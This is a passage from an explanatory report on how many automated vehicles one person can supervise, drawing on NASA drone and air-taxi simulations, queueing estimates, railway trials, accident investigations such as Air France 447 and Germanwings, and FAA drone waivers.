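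Only three people used each aid, so the percentages are rough. Cummings and Mitchell also counted a problem as unnoticed whenever the supervisor was doing nothing, even though the supervisor could have been thinking about what to do. Even so, the gap between 35 and 264 seconds is large enough to suggest that a reliable alarm would help more than faster controls. The supervisor would still have to find any problem that the alarm missed.

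### When several vehicles need help at once

Average demand can make a supervisor's job look much easier than it is. If each of 20 vehicles needs help 2% of the time, an average of only 0.4 vehicles need help at any moment. If the vehicles' problems are independent, the chance that none needs help is 0.98^20, or about 67%, and the chance that exactly one does is 27%. Two or more need help at once the remaining 6% of the time, so for about 29 minutes of an eight-hour shift, at least one vehicle has to wait.

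A storm or network fault can make many vehicles need help at the same time, so their requests are no longer independent. Suppose a fault affects all 20 vehicles together 1% of the time, and their separate problems account for another 1%. Each vehicle still needs help about 2% of the time. Two or more need it at once only 2.7% of the time, which is less often than if all their problems were independent, but for more than a third of that time one supervisor must help all 20. A company that recorded only how often requests overlapped would miss how many vehicles were involved.

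Sharing vehicles among supervisors helps when problems arise independently. If two people supervise 20 vehicles each, at least one of them has a vehicle waiting about 12% of the time. If they share all 40, a vehicle waits only when three or more need help, which happens about 5% of the time. This is one attraction of what NASA calls m:N operations, in which a team of m people manages N aircraft. But sharing helps little when a storm affects the whole fleet, and a supervisor who receives an unfamiliar aircraft needs time to find out what it is doing.

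Slides from NASA list a drone-delivery goal of one person for four drones at first, and four people for 400 in the long term. If those four people were busy 70% of the time, each drone would get only about 25 seconds of one person's attention an hour. A single difficult landing could use up several hours' worth of a drone's share.

### NASA's air-taxi and drone studies

Radio calls can fill a supervisor's time even when every aircraft is working properly. *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations* (Saephan and Sadler, 2025) describes a NASA simulation in which 12 licensed pilots supervised either four or 12 air taxis between San Jose and San Francisco. A northbound flight required seven calls to air traffic control, for example to ask permission to cross an airport's airspace.

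With 12 aircraft, the pilots rated their workload close to the top of the scale, significantly higher than with four. Mistakes such as using the wrong call sign or radio frequency were common in both cases, so even four aircraft were not easy to handle. Pilots also tried sending messages by datalink, alone or combined with voice. They responded much faster by voice but made the most errors that way, and the method did not significantly affect their workload. The simulation mainly tested communication, so it is weak evidence on how many aircraft a pilot could supervise if one lost power.

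Saephan and Sadler use the recorded calls to model the supervisor as a queue. In such a queue, where calls arrive at random and vary in length, the average wait is the share of time the supervisor is busy, divided by the share they are free, multiplied by the average length of a call. With 12 aircraft, calls averaged 13.6 seconds, so a supervisor who is busy 40% of the time would keep a call waiting nine seconds on average. At 70% the wait would be 32 seconds, and at 90% about two minutes. Adding an aircraft when the supervisor is already busy can therefore cause far more delay than adding the first few did.

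Saephan and Sadler cite research that found supervisors perform worse when they are busy more than 70% of the time or less than 40%. An operation with very reliable drones might therefore have to add vehicles or other work to keep its supervisor alert, which would leave less spare time for an emergency.

Researchers at NASA's Langley centre flew five drones at once with a separate supervisor for each, then simulated one person supervising several, according to Aerospace America. Participants said they could focus on only one problem at a time and would need automation to handle the routine work. When shown mock-up displays for ten vehicles, they worried that the amount of information would reduce their attention to everything else. The researchers concluded that going from four vehicles to ten would change the job fundamentally and probably require a new display.

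Virginia Stouffer, the president of a consultancy, attended the presentation and took this to mean that more than four vehicles would be a problem. But Michael Politowicz, one of the researchers, said the limit depends on what the operator has to do. The mock-ups did not move, so participants were predicting how they would cope with ten vehicles. Their predictions are useful for designing a display but can't establish a safe limit.

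Estimates from other experiments also vary widely. Cummings and Mitchell cite simulations in which one person controlled one to 12 aircraft, while slides from NASA (2024) cite a 2019 estimate of four to eight robots. Aptima's *NASA Ames March meeting continues progress to integrate unmanned aircraft systems (UAS)* (2025) describes research, presented at the 2025 meeting of NASA's working group, in which communication requirements affected workload more than the number of drones did. Commercial UAV News lists air traffic density, the size of the area and the operator's role as other influences. DRONELIFE reports that NASA's group, formerly the m:N Working Group, has dropped the ratio from its name.

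### Driving a train by tablet

Remote train operation usually involves one train at a time, because the operator takes over only after the automation has a problem. In the German ARTE project, researchers from DLR and the Technical University of Berlin tested whether people could drive a train with a tablet computer. Naumann and Dreßler describe three user tests, on a model railway, a test track and public railway infrastructure. Participants used the tablet in the driver's cab, in the passenger compartment, beside the track and in a control room.

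The researchers measured performance, usability and acceptance. They concluded that driving by tablet was feasible, especially with staff still on board, and identified improvements to the display and the technical equipment.

Naumann and Dreßler's summary gives no error rates or stopping distances, so "practicable" does not mean as safe as having a driver in the cab. Someone who knows a test is about to start is better prepared than an on-call operator, who may be doing other work when an alarm sounds. A harder test would interrupt that work without notice and measure how long the operator took to understand why the train had stopped.

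### Controllers' workload when trains drive themselves

In the Dutch simulation for Europe's Rail, seven teams of traffic controllers, network controllers and train drivers managed the busy line through Schiphol Airport. Network controllers reroute or cancel trains across a larger area than traffic controllers cover. Each team handled several delayed trains and then a larger disruption, first with ordinary trains and later with GoA2 trains, which drive themselves between stations with a driver in the cab. The table gives their average workload on a seven-point scale.

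| Situation and role | Ordinary trains | GoA2 trains |
|---|---|---|
| Delays: traffic controllers | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Delays: network controllers | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| Delays: train drivers | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| Disruption: traffic controllers | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| Disruption: network controllers | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| Disruption: train drivers | 3.0 | 3.2 |

The controllers' workload was significantly higher with GoA2 trains during the delays, but the difference during the disruption was not statistically significant. Most of the extra work came from changing the timetable. Dutch traffic controllers normally handle a small delay by changing when a route is set, without changing the planned times. The automated trains followed the planned times, so network controllers had to replan a delayed train's path in the computer.

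Every team did the GoA2 sessions second, with the same delays and disruptions as in the first sessions. Participants said the repetition made the GoA2 sessions easier, so practice probably hid some of the extra workload. But the software was unfinished, sometimes broke down and could not detect conflicts between trains, so a better traffic management system might remove much of the additional work. Because of the technical problems, the researchers did not analyse how well the teams kept trains running. The results therefore show how hard people felt they were working, but not whether they made more mistakes.

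If automation on each train reduces the driver's work but adds replanning in the control room, any plan to let one controller oversee more trains has to account for both effects.

### Delayed communication and underwater vehicles

Olsen and Goodrich compare a slow communication link to neglect, because in both cases the robot must operate without instructions for a while. Techniques for coping with delay, such as letting a robot follow a series of waypoints, therefore also help one person supervise several robots.

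Fan-out can be high even for a vehicle that nobody can help in time. Suppose an AUV surfaces every two hours and needs ten minutes of attention each time. The basic formula gives a fan-out of 120 ÷ 10 + 1, or 13 vehicles. But if one develops a fault at a random moment during a dive, it will take an hour on average before anyone can find out, even if the supervisor has nothing else to do. Cummings and Mitchell warn that waiting can be extremely hazardous for underwater vehicles that have to surface to communicate.

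Better displays could help operators get more from the few messages that arrive. Fay, Roberts and Stanton, in *Exploring Ecological Interface Design for Future ROV Capabilities in Maritime Command*, suggest drawing a circle on the map to show how far a vehicle can travel with its remaining fuel, so the operator doesn't have to work this out from a number. They also suggest showing why the system chose a route, for example because the current is weaker there. Their paper does not test these proposals on operators. For an AUV, the circle would also need to show how old the last report was, because the vehicle may have used a lot of energy since then.

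Even a short delay matters when a remote operator steers continuously. If video and commands each take half a second to arrive, a drone flying at 15 metres per second travels 15 metres before it can respond to what the camera recorded. It travels further while the operator reacts. The operator may then overcorrect because the effect of the first correction has not yet appeared on the screen. Giving the drone a destination avoids this problem, but the drone must then handle obstacles itself.

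### A remote supervisor compared with a co-pilot

A co-pilot feels the aircraft bank, shake or slow down without looking at anything. A remote supervisor has to get the same information from a screen, and according to *FleetScape* (2026), many drone displays split it between camera views, maps and panels of numbers. The supervisor may also have to rotate the picture mentally. If a drone flies south on a map with north at the top, its left is on the right of the screen, and a supervisor in a hurry can easily confuse the two.

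The ARTE tests suggest a way to measure how much it matters whether a driver can feel the train move. A person driving by tablet in the passenger compartment can feel the train brake, but a person in the control room cannot. If both used the same video and controls, comparing how accurately they stopped the train would help separate the effect of motion from the effect of using a tablet.

A remote supervisor also does not share the passengers' physical risk. A co-pilot on board has a personal reason to object to a dangerous decision, and passengers may find that reassuring. But smoke or a loss of cabin pressure cannot disable someone on the ground, who may also find it easier to think calmly. Simulator experiments are poor evidence either way because nobody in them is in danger, including the pilots who sit side by side.

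A supervisor who divides attention among several aircraft can be slow to notice a problem. Suppose a supervisor checks 12 air taxis in turn for ten seconds each and has no other work. Each aircraft gets a look every two minutes, so a problem that does not set off an alarm goes unseen for a minute on average. In that minute, an air taxi flying at 60 metres per second would travel 3.6 kilometres. The supervisor might also miss the problem on the first look, since even the experienced airline pilots in Casner and Schooler's experiment missed a quarter of their call-outs while monitoring a single aircraft.

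## What accident investigations show about shared control

Accidents are some of the best evidence of how a check between two people, or between a person and a machine, fails in real operation. They usually take people by surprise, unlike simulator sessions, and investigators can often reconstruct them second by second from recorders.

### What an investigation can establish

Investigators can establish the chain of events and conditions that led to a crash, but not how often the same error leads to one, because they rarely hear about the flights on which a colleague caught it.

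Someone who read only the accident reports of two-person crews might conclude that the second person was useless, because those reports leave out the errors the crews caught. Suppose two-person crews catch 99 of every 100 dangerous errors, lone operators catch 90, and every missed error causes an accident. After 1,000 errors each, the crews have had ten accidents and the lone operators 100, but in all ten of the crews' accidents a second person failed to catch the error.

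Investigators also know the outcome, so they can pick out the one warning that mattered from a dozen that the crew heard at once. Careful investigators therefore state how sure they are of each finding. The Japan Transport Safety Board's *Railway Accident Investigation Report* (2021), on a driverless train that ran backwards, grades its findings from "certain" down through "highly probable" and "probable" to "likely". The board was certain that the train had set off in the wrong direction, but thought it only "likely" that the companies had overlooked the hazard because they coordinated the design poorly. Investigators usually have to infer what people overlooked, whereas a broken cable leaves physical evidence.

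### Two pilots with the same bad information

Air France Flight 447 had three pilots on board when its speed readings failed over the Atlantic on 1 June 2009. Two were at the controls and the captain was resting. BEA, France's civil aviation accident investigator, published its final report in 2012, with a detailed account of what each pilot did.

The captain had been the monitoring pilot for the first part of the flight. He listened while the two co-pilots briefed each other, then left the cockpit at about 02:02. The co-pilot in the right seat remained the pilot flying and stood in for the captain. The co-pilot in the left seat, who had about 6,500 flying hours, took over monitoring.

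At 02:10:05 the autopilot disconnected. The pilot flying announced that he had the controls and pulled the nose up. Eleven seconds later the monitoring pilot said that they had lost the speeds. He read the warning messages aloud, though in no clear order, then noticed that the aircraft was climbing and asked his colleague several times to descend. Up to this point he was doing much of what a monitoring pilot should do.

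The pilot flying lowered the nose, but not enough to stop the climb. BEA calls the monitoring pilot's instructions imprecise because he did not name a target altitude or nose angle. He probably took the partial correction as a sign that his colleague would complete it, and went back to diagnosing the fault. He then switched the source of the speed data on the other pilot's display. The original source was about to recover, so the switch kept the false reading on the display longer.

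The continuous stall warning began at 02:10:51 and sounded for 54 seconds, but neither pilot mentioned it. Another alert had sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds since the autopilot disconnected, and BEA could not rule out that the crew failed to identify the stall warning in the noise. The pilot flying may have believed that the aircraft was going too fast, which calls for nearly the opposite response than a stall does. The monitoring pilot was busy calling the captain.

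The monitoring pilot's attempt to take over also failed. At 02:11:37 he said "controls to the left" and took priority for his sidestick, but the pilot flying took priority back almost at once without saying anything. The spoken exchange that airline crews use to transfer control would at least have exposed the disagreement.

The captain came back 97 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, having been away for less than ten minutes. The aircraft was still fairly close to the altitude where he had left it, but was falling at about 10,000 feet per minute. The stall warning stopped within seconds of his return. His colleagues told him that they had lost control and had tried everything. BEA thinks he would have had to question them to understand what had happened, and that the urgency prevented this. The aircraft hit the sea less than three minutes after his return, killing all 228 people on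 board.

The captain's return shows a risk of eMCO, in which a resting pilot would sometimes have to rejoin a colleague in trouble. A pilot who misses the first minute and a half of an emergency may see only its confusing result. But the pilots who had stayed in the cockpit did little better, so the accident gives little reason to think that a second pilot at the controls would be enough.

BEA also studied earlier flights that had lost their speed readings. Those crews survived, and they often told investigators that they too had doubted the stall warning. Such doubt was therefore common and usually survivable, and a reader who knew only about Flight 447 would overestimate how often it leads to a crash.

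Training may partly explain the difference between what the crew knew and what they did. They had practised a loss of speed readings a few months earlier, but the exercise did not include the stream of warning messages that the monitoring pilot read out. BEA suggests this is why they did not connect the failure with the procedure for it.

### A crew with people to spare

The crew of Qantas Flight 32 successfully divided the work of handling a much larger number of failures. On 4 November 2010, an engine of the Airbus A380 broke apart a few minutes after takeoff from Singapore, and fragments cut through wiring, fuel tanks and pipes in the wing. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau investigated and described how the crew responded.

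Five pilots happened to be in the cockpit: the captain, the first officer, a second officer, a check captain assessing the captain, and a more senior check captain supervising the assessment. The captain flew while the first officer spent about 50 minutes working through the warning messages. The others helped check their actions, and the second officer went into the cabin to look at the damage.

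The crew first tried to calculate a landing distance and got no answer. They knew the runway was dry, so they removed the wet-runway settings and tried again. The new result showed the aircraft could stop with about 100 metres to spare. They landed, and none of the 469 people on board was hurt.

On Air France 447, one monitoring pilot had to diagnose the fault, watch the flight path and get help within a minute. On Qantas 32, different people could do these jobs at the same time, and one of them could also leave the cockpit to collect information the instruments did not show.

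Besides extra people, the Qantas crew had usable speed readings, nearly two hours to respond and an aircraft that remained controllable, so the case doesn't prove that five pilots would have saved Flight 447. It also isn't a typical example of the two-pilot model, since three of the five would not have been there on a normal short flight. But it shows how much work one serious failure can create, which matters for any proposal that leaves a single pilot to handle the first part of that work.

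### A captain locked out of the cockpit

The captain of Germanwings Flight 9525 was a fit, qualified second pilot who could not reach the controls. On 24 March 2015 he was monitoring while the co-pilot flew an Airbus A320 from Barcelona to Düsseldorf. In cruise, the captain handed over the radio and left the cockpit. In its 2016 report, the BEA concluded that the co-pilot, who was seriously mentally ill, had waited until he was alone and then deliberately put the aircraft into a descent. He kept the captain locked out, and the aircraft hit a mountain about ten minutes later, killing all 150 people on board.

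About four minutes after leaving the cockpit, the captain asked to be let back in. He spent the remaining six and a half minutes calling, knocking and finally trying to break down the door. Air traffic controllers saw the aircraft leave its assigned altitude and called repeatedly without an answer. The aircraft was transmitting the altitude the co-pilot had selected, but French controllers' screens did not yet display it. If they had, the controllers might have become concerned sooner, but they still could only have called. A ground-proximity warning sounded in the cockpit for the last 25 seconds, but the warning system could not make the aircraft climb.

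Manufacturers had strengthened cockpit doors to keep attackers out. Cabin crew had an emergency code in case both pilots became incapacitated, but someone inside could refuse the request, since an attacker might have forced a flight attendant to reveal the code. The designers assumed that whoever was inside the cockpit could be trusted. That assumption is usually right, but it allowed one person inside to prevent everyone else from intervening.

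A monitor for incapacitation might not have helped either, because the co-pilot was awake and making inputs. The recorder picked up his breathing almost until the end, and he adjusted the speed setting several times. Shively and colleagues propose that automation might take over from a pilot who leaves the route without a plausible explanation. This would address such a case more directly, but it carries its own risks.

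BEA considered several changes to the cockpit door, including fingerprint scanners and keys that pilots could take with them, according to FlightGlobal, an aviation news outlet. It judged that these would weaken security or add cost with little benefit. In its own analysis, EASA favoured keeping at least two people in the cockpit, which it thought would reduce the threat to some extent. When one pilot leaves, the second person in the cockpit would normally be a flight attendant, who can open the door and call for help but cannot fly the aircraft.

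Investigators also found that on the outbound flight that morning, while the captain was out of the cockpit, the co-pilot had briefly selected the same very low altitude several times. The aircraft was already descending on a controller's instruction, and the selections had no effect on its path. Investigators discovered them only because the later crash gave them a reason to examine the recorder.

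### A change of console

US Customs and Border Protection lost a Predator B drone near Nogales, Arizona, on the night of 25 April 2006 through a handover between two consoles in the same room. FlightGlobal reported that the consoles were almost identical. A qualified pilot normally flew from one while a payload operator aimed the camera from the other, but either console could control the aircraft.

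The same lever had a different function at each console. At the pilot's console it controlled the engine's fuel valve, and its middle position shut the engine down. At the payload operator's console it controlled the camera's iris, and the middle position locked the current setting. A checklist therefore required the crew to match the positions of the two levers before transferring control between consoles.

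The pilot's console locked up, and he moved control to the payload operator's console without going through the checklist. The fuel valve closed and the engine stopped. He saw that the drone was losing height but did not work out why. He then cut the link to the drone so that it would climb and fly a preset route, but it needed a working engine to do so.

The NTSB named the skipped checklist and the absence of a flight instructor as probable causes. Customs and Border Protection had allowed this pilot to fly the Predator B only with an instructor in the ground station. The payload operator was no substitute for the instructor because the operator's job did not include checking the pilot's procedures.

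The NTSB listed the console's repeated, unresolved lockups as a factor in the accident. According to the extract from its factual report in SKYbrary's *Q9, vicinity Nogales USA, 2006*, the crew had already delayed takeoff because they could not establish a link between the aircraft and the pilot's console. An instructor might have insisted on the checklist, or on fixing the console before the flight.

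Software could have done this check better than either of them. It could block every transfer of control until the levers match, and the stress of a frozen screen would not affect it. An airline cockpit largely avoids the problem because both pilots use the same engine levers, which do the same thing whichever pilot is flying.

### A test car with one operator

Uber's Advanced Technologies Group once sent out its self-driving test cars with two people, one of them in the driver's seat. It had stopped sending the second person by the evening of 18 March 2018, when one of its cars killed a pedestrian crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was on its second lap of an established test route and, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, had been driving itself for about 19 minutes.

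The automation tracked the pedestrian until the crash, but never classified her as one or correctly predicted her path. Its designers had not allowed for people who cross outside a crosswalk, as WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* explains. With 1.2 seconds left, the system classified her as a bicycle moving into the car's path, too late to brake safely and avoid her.

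The operator was the only other check. Tempe police determined that she was watching a television programme while the car drove. The NTSB, whose findings are summarised in ISHN's *NTSB report on deadly automated vehicle crash slams Uber for safety lack*, concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. It also criticised the managers, who could review operators' behaviour but rarely did. Removing the second operator made this poor oversight worse.

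Skitka's experiment gives some reason to doubt that the missing operator would have improved monitoring, since pairs of students watching the same automation did no better than students working alone. In Uber's early tests, the second person in the car also had to record how the system behaved, and had no brake pedal.

But a colleague in the next seat could have helped by noticing the phone, even without seeing the pedestrian. Most people would hesitate to watch a video beside a colleague who expects them to watch the road, and the colleague could object if they did. An airline's second pilot has some of the same effect just by being there. A company can easily overlook this effect when it lists a second operator's tasks and finds that software can do them.

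A driver-monitoring camera could provide some of that pressure, as long as somebody acts on what it records. Uber could already check on its operators, but the NTSB criticized its managers for seldom doing so.

### An autopilot nobody had switched off

A larger crew can also share the same mistaken belief about the automation. HMNZS *Manawanui*, a New Zealand navy ship with 75 people on board, ran aground off Samoa on 5 October 2024 and sank the next day. Schuler (2025) reports on the court of inquiry into the loss in *Loss of New Zealand Navy Ship Linked to Training Deficiencies, Autopilot Confusion*. According to DCN, an Australian shipping news outlet, the inquiry confirmed that the main cause was the crew's failure to disconnect the autopilot, and it found 12 contributing factors.

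The ship was surveying the seabed near a reef. When the crew prepared to turn to starboard, the ship was about half a nautical mile from the reef and heading towards it at six knots, so they had roughly five minutes before reaching it. The ship did not respond as they expected. They thought the thrusters were faulty, but the autopilot was holding the course that someone had set.

The people on the bridge had five minutes, much longer than in most of these accidents, and could see where the ship was going, but they wrongly assumed it was under manual control. Reading the autopilot's mode aloud, as airline pilots do, would have helped more than adding another person who made the same assumption.

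### A driverless train that ran backwards

On 1 June 2019, a driverless five-car train on the Kanazawa Seaside Line in Yokohama set off in the wrong direction from the Shin-Sugita terminus and hit the buffer at the end of the track. The supervisors had no sign of trouble until after the collision, which injured 17 of the 25 passengers, 12 of them seriously.

The Japan Transport Safety Board traced the reversal to a worn cable and a design that concealed the break:

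1. On the train's previous outbound run, the cable that told the motors to go outbound broke. The train carried on normally, because the motor controls remembered the last direction they had received.
2. At the far end of the line, the train turned round. The separate cable for the inbound direction still worked, so the motor controls switched to inbound and the train returned to Shin-Sugita.
3. There, the system on the ground ordered the train to go outbound again. The broken cable carried no signal, and the motor controls kept the inbound setting in their memory.
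4. Another circuit, which selected the front of the train, had changed to outbound correctly. The train reported the state of that circuit to the ground system, which treated it as confirmation and sent the command to depart.

The train reached 25 km/h in eight seconds, but the buffer could withstand a collision at only up to 10 km/h. Two dispatchers in a control room were watching all the trains and stations on the line, and they received no alarm before the train departed. Their first sign of trouble was an indication that the train's emergency brake had come on. Then a passenger called to say that the train had gone the wrong way. Station staff heard an unfamiliar noise just before the crash but could not see the train.

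Automatic protection did not help either. It allowed the train up to 40 km/h, as it would for a normal departure, and could not detect this kind of backward movement. The recorder data show the stricter end-of-track signal only after the speed had dropped sharply, when the train had already reached the buffer. The systems that drive and limit the train were separate, but both used the same wrong information about its direction of travel.

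The original design might have prevented the accident. It had the train report the signal that the motors actually received. The railway and the vehicle manufacturer changed this during design reviews to avoid false errors when a train backed up slightly to correct its stopping position. The change prevented those errors, but it also removed the comparison that would have exposed the broken cable.

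A driver in the cab could probably have stopped the train. If it accelerated steadily, the driver noticed the platform moving the wrong way and braked after three seconds, and the brakes slowed the train by one metre per second squared, it would have stopped after about seven metres, with more than 17 metres left before the buffer. This was an unusually easy case for a person, because the error was obvious from on board and the train was starting from rest. Whether driverless trains need drivers depends on how often such failures happen compared with the mistakes drivers make, which we cannot judge from one accident.

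### An underwater vehicle beyond reach

In 2005 a British team's autonomous underwater vehicle (AUV), Autosub2, completed a 25-kilometre journey beneath the Fimbul Ice Shelf in Antarctica, the first of its kind. The team sent it back for another dive and lost it. They knew where it was but could do nothing about it.

Nobody could supervise the dive. The project's scientific coordinator, quoted in Fazackerley's *'The ice pack may shut the door in our face'* (2005), compared it unfavourably with operating a spacecraft near Saturn because his team could not send commands to the vehicle. The vehicle apparently floated up towards the surface and was stopped by some 200 metres of ice. King's *AUVs Under Ice* reports that its emergency beacon was heard and places the loss about 14 kilometres from the edge of the shelf. According to the National Oceanography Centre's *The Story of Autosub*, the beacon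 system gave the team a precise location, but they could not recover the vehicle.

Investigators could not identify the cause of Autosub2's loss without the vehicle. Strutt (2006), in *Report of the inquiry into the loss of Autosub2 under the Fimbulisen*, concluded that the vehicle was as likely to have lost power as to have received an internal command to abort. The inquiry then estimated the source of the underlying fault.

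| Likely source of the fault | Estimated probability |
|---|---|
| Manufacturing or assembly | 52% |
| Maintenance | 25% |
| Design | 14% |
| Operations | 7% |
| External factors | 1% |

These figures are judgements about possible failures, and no one could check them against the wreck. If they are right, there is a 77% chance that the cause lay in how people built and maintained the vehicle. A supervisor with a perfect video link might have watched a connector leak without being able to repair it. A second engineer who inspected the connectors before the dive could have helped more.

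The inquiry found that the team followed sound engineering practice but had no formal procedure for assessing reliability or technical risk. It considered this a major management weakness. The loss later prompted Southampton engineers and others to model how AUVs fail. The lost vehicle's successor, Autosub3, surveyed beneath another Antarctic glacier in 2009. The team could accept a risky dive partly because nobody was on board. Insurance would have cost more than a replacement.

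### Absent, misled or powerless

The failures fall into three groups, according to what stopped another person from helping. Air France 447 belongs in two of them because the captain's position differed from the co-pilots'.

| Why the check failed | Who could have made it | What might have helped |
|---|---|---|
| The person was absent | Second operator in Tempe; instructor at Nogales; Air France captain when the autopilot disconnected | Restoring the person, or giving a specific check to a machine |
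| The person was present but misled | Air France monitoring pilot; *Manawanui*'s bridge crew; dispatchers in Yokohama | A separate source of information, and a habit of comparing it |
| The person knew of the danger but could not act | Germanwings captain and air traffic controllers; Autosub2's team | Access to the controls, or a safe response built into the vehicle |

The number of cases in each row means little, since investigators and teachers tend to pick accidents that illustrate something. The differences between the remedies matter more. A third dispatcher in Yokohama would have seen the same normal display as the other two. Better information would not have let the Germanwings captain back into the locked cockpit. Adding a person makes sense mainly for the accidents in the first row, and even there, a lever interlock might have been enough at Nogales.

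Not all older accidents fit this pattern. The flight engineer on United 173 was powerless only in a social sense, as no locked door kept him from the controls. The crew of Eastern 401 had working altimeters that nobody was watching. Moving one of that crew to a control room would have changed what that person could see and touch, but would not by itself have made them check the altitude.

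## Records of automated vehicles in service

Accident reports leave out journeys on which nothing went wrong, so they cannot give an accident rate. Service records can, if they include the number of both failures and journeys. Most published figures come from the companies that run the vehicles, and many include only one of these numbers.

### Driverless metros

Metros have the longest record, with more than 40 years of driverless passenger service. Their serious accidents include one in Osaka in 1993, when a train overran its terminus and more than 200 people were hurt, and one in Yokohama in 2019, when a train ran in the wrong direction. To judge whether drivers would have done better, we would need to know how far the driverless trains travelled and the accident record of a similar line with drivers.

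Even comparing the same metro line before and after it switched to driverless trains is an imperfect way to measure the effect of automation. Paris converted Line 1 in 2011 and 2012, after installing doors along the platform edges. People who fall or jump onto the track are a major cause of death on metros, and the doors prevent most of these deaths whether or not the train has a driver. If deaths fell after the conversion, the doors would account for much of the drop.

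The same reliability figure can also result from minor or serious failures. Copenhagen's metro, driverless since it opened in 2002, has typically reported that about 98% or 99% of planned departures run. On a line with a train every two minutes for 20 hours a day, 1% is six departures out of 600. Six separate cancellations would inconvenience few people, but a single 12-minute stoppage, which also loses six departures, could leave passengers shut in a tunnel.

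Driverless metros still employ people who can reach a stopped train. Copenhagen's stewards move between trains and stations, help passengers and can drive a train by hand if the automation fails. London's Docklands Light Railway keeps an attendant on every train.

### Rio Tinto's ore trains

The mining company Rio Tinto runs driverless trains between its iron ore mines and ports in north-western Australia. The first loaded train ran in July 2018, and by the end of that year the company had counted more than a million kilometres travelled without a driver. Controllers supervise the trains from Perth, about 1,500 km away. A typical return trip is about 800 km, so a million kilometres is only around 1,250 trips.

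Rio Tinto estimated that its train drivers had been travelling about 1.5 million km a year by road to change shifts mid-journey. Removing those trips reduces the risk of car crashes, a part of the safety benefit that train accident counts don't include.

Automated trains still have accidents. In May 2024 a driverless ore train ran into stationary wagons. Nobody was hurt, but a similar collision between passenger trains could have killed many people, so the lack of injuries is due to the cargo as well as the automation.

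Rio Tinto also owns the track and the trains, controls who may enter the line, and has cameras at the public level crossings. If a train stops in the desert, its ore can sit there until a maintenance team arrives. A main-line railway that mixes passenger and freight trains from several companies has much less control over its surroundings.

### Drones per pilot in US approvals

The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver and Authorization* (2024) allowed one remote pilot at Wing, Alphabet's drone company, to fly up to five drones at once, and the FAA's *Certificate of Waiver* (2025) allowed up to 50.

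| Condition | Up to 5 drones | Up to 50 drones |
|---|---|---|
| Period | December 2024 to December 2028 | 28 May to 31 August 2025 |
| Maximum speed | 150 mph in a straight line | Normal limit of 100 mph |
| Maximum height | Normal limit of 400 feet | 200 feet, or 400 with advance notice to other pilots |
| People in the area | Only those taking part | Only those taking part |
| Watching for other aircraft | Observers cover at least two miles around the drones | A receiver picks up signals from nearby aircraft, and the crew follows the plan in Wing's application |

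Faster drones leave less time to react. At 150 mph, a drone crosses two miles in 48 seconds, and an observer has to spot an approaching aircraft and tell the pilot within that time.

For the larger group, Wing had to plan the routes in advance and program the drones to follow them. A geofence, a software boundary, had to keep them inside the permitted area. Each drone needed an independent system to end its flight safely if the main controls failed, and alarms had to alert the pilot to a lost link or a drone leaving the area. These measures raise fan-out by reducing how often each drone needs attention.

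The FAA also kept part of the airline model. Both waivers require training in crew resource management and a briefing on everyone's position and responsibilities. The pilot therefore works with other people on the ground, whom the ratio of one pilot to 50 drones leaves out.

Both waivers exclude bystanders from the area, so neither figure is a ratio for delivering parcels to homes. The figures are also maximums. A waiver for 50 drones does not show that Wing flew 50 at once, or how often the pilot had to step in.

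In March 2024 the FAA allowed one operator to fly up to three agricultural drones at night without observers, as long as the operator could see them, according to the National Agricultural Aviation Association's *UAS “Advanced Operations” Exemptions* (2024). The drone manufacturer Hylio had applied for the exemption. A drone over a field has fewer people beneath it than one over a town, but a low-flying crop-spraying aeroplane could still cross its path.

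Zipline, which delivers medical supplies and other goods by drone, used to station observers along its US routes to watch the sky. FreightWaves' *Zipline secures key operational approval for drone package deliveries* describes the microphones that replaced them, which can detect aircraft up to two miles away. Onboard receivers also pick up signals from aircraft that transmit their position. Zipline reports tens of thousands of miles of real-world flying and tens of thousands of test encounters with other aircraft. The encounters are more informative than the mileage because a drone can fly a long way without meeting another aircraft. To show how reliably the system detects aircraft, Zipline would also need to publish how many it missed.

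In an exemption for UPS Flight Forward, the delivery company's drone airline, the FAA describes a plan to move pilots from the flight sites to a centre in Kentucky, where they would fly drones in North Carolina, Florida and Ohio. Pilots in one room can share work between sites, but they can no longer see the local weather for themselves.

By 2026, seven drone operators held air carrier certificates, and the FAA counted more than 2,000 agricultural drone operators. These figures show how far the industry has grown, but they don't include how many pilots the operators employ for each drone in the air.

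### The BEYOND programme's totals

BEYOND is an FAA programme in which state, local and tribal governments work with companies to test drone operations. In its first phase, which began in 2020, participants logged more than 70,000 flights, including more than 48,000 beyond the pilot's line of sight, according to RTTNews (2026). The second phase will add as many as eight lead participants.

A little over two-thirds of the programme's flights were beyond line of sight. The totals don't include the number of accidents or pilot interventions, and they count a two-minute delivery and an hour-long pipeline inspection as one flight each.

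Even if none of the 48,000 flights had ended in a serious accident, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 16,000 flights, at 95% confidence. That rate might be acceptable for a small drone over farmland, but it would be far too high for an airliner. For drones, counting close calls and interventions would therefore be more useful than waiting for enough crashes to measure a rate.

The FAA used data from the programme in developing its rule for flights beyond line of sight. To judge how many drones one person can safely supervise, it would also need to compare similar flights with different numbers of drones per person, because a low accident rate with one pilot per drone would be little evidence that the same pilot could safely supervise 20.

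### Aborted underwater missions

AUV operators often measure reliability by counting missions that end early. Thieme and Utne, in *A risk model for autonomous marine systems and operation*, cite a study in which 14.8% of missions by the REMUS 100, a small AUV for surveying the seabed, ended early. The records were not detailed enough to separate vehicle faults from operator mistakes.

Thieme and Utne at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) examined the logs of nine REMUS 100 missions. One ended early because a thruster failed. With so few missions, the true rate of such failures could be from under 1% to about 48%.

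An abort can also save a vehicle, so teams need to record why each mission ended, whether the vehicle came back and whether its data were usable.

### A model of human-autonomy collaboration

To estimate how people and an AUV perform together, Thieme and Utne built a Bayesian belief network. This is a diagram in which boxes represent factors, such as training, and arrows show which factors influence others. A table of probabilities for each box gives the chance of each outcome, depending on the boxes that feed into it. The calculation works roughly as follows:

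1. The model starts with the condition of each input. For training, it gives a 66.7% chance of the worst state, 25% of the middle state and 8.3% of the best.
2. It combines these inputs into two main factors, the performance of the people and the performance of the vehicle's autonomous functions. Each can be low, medium or high.
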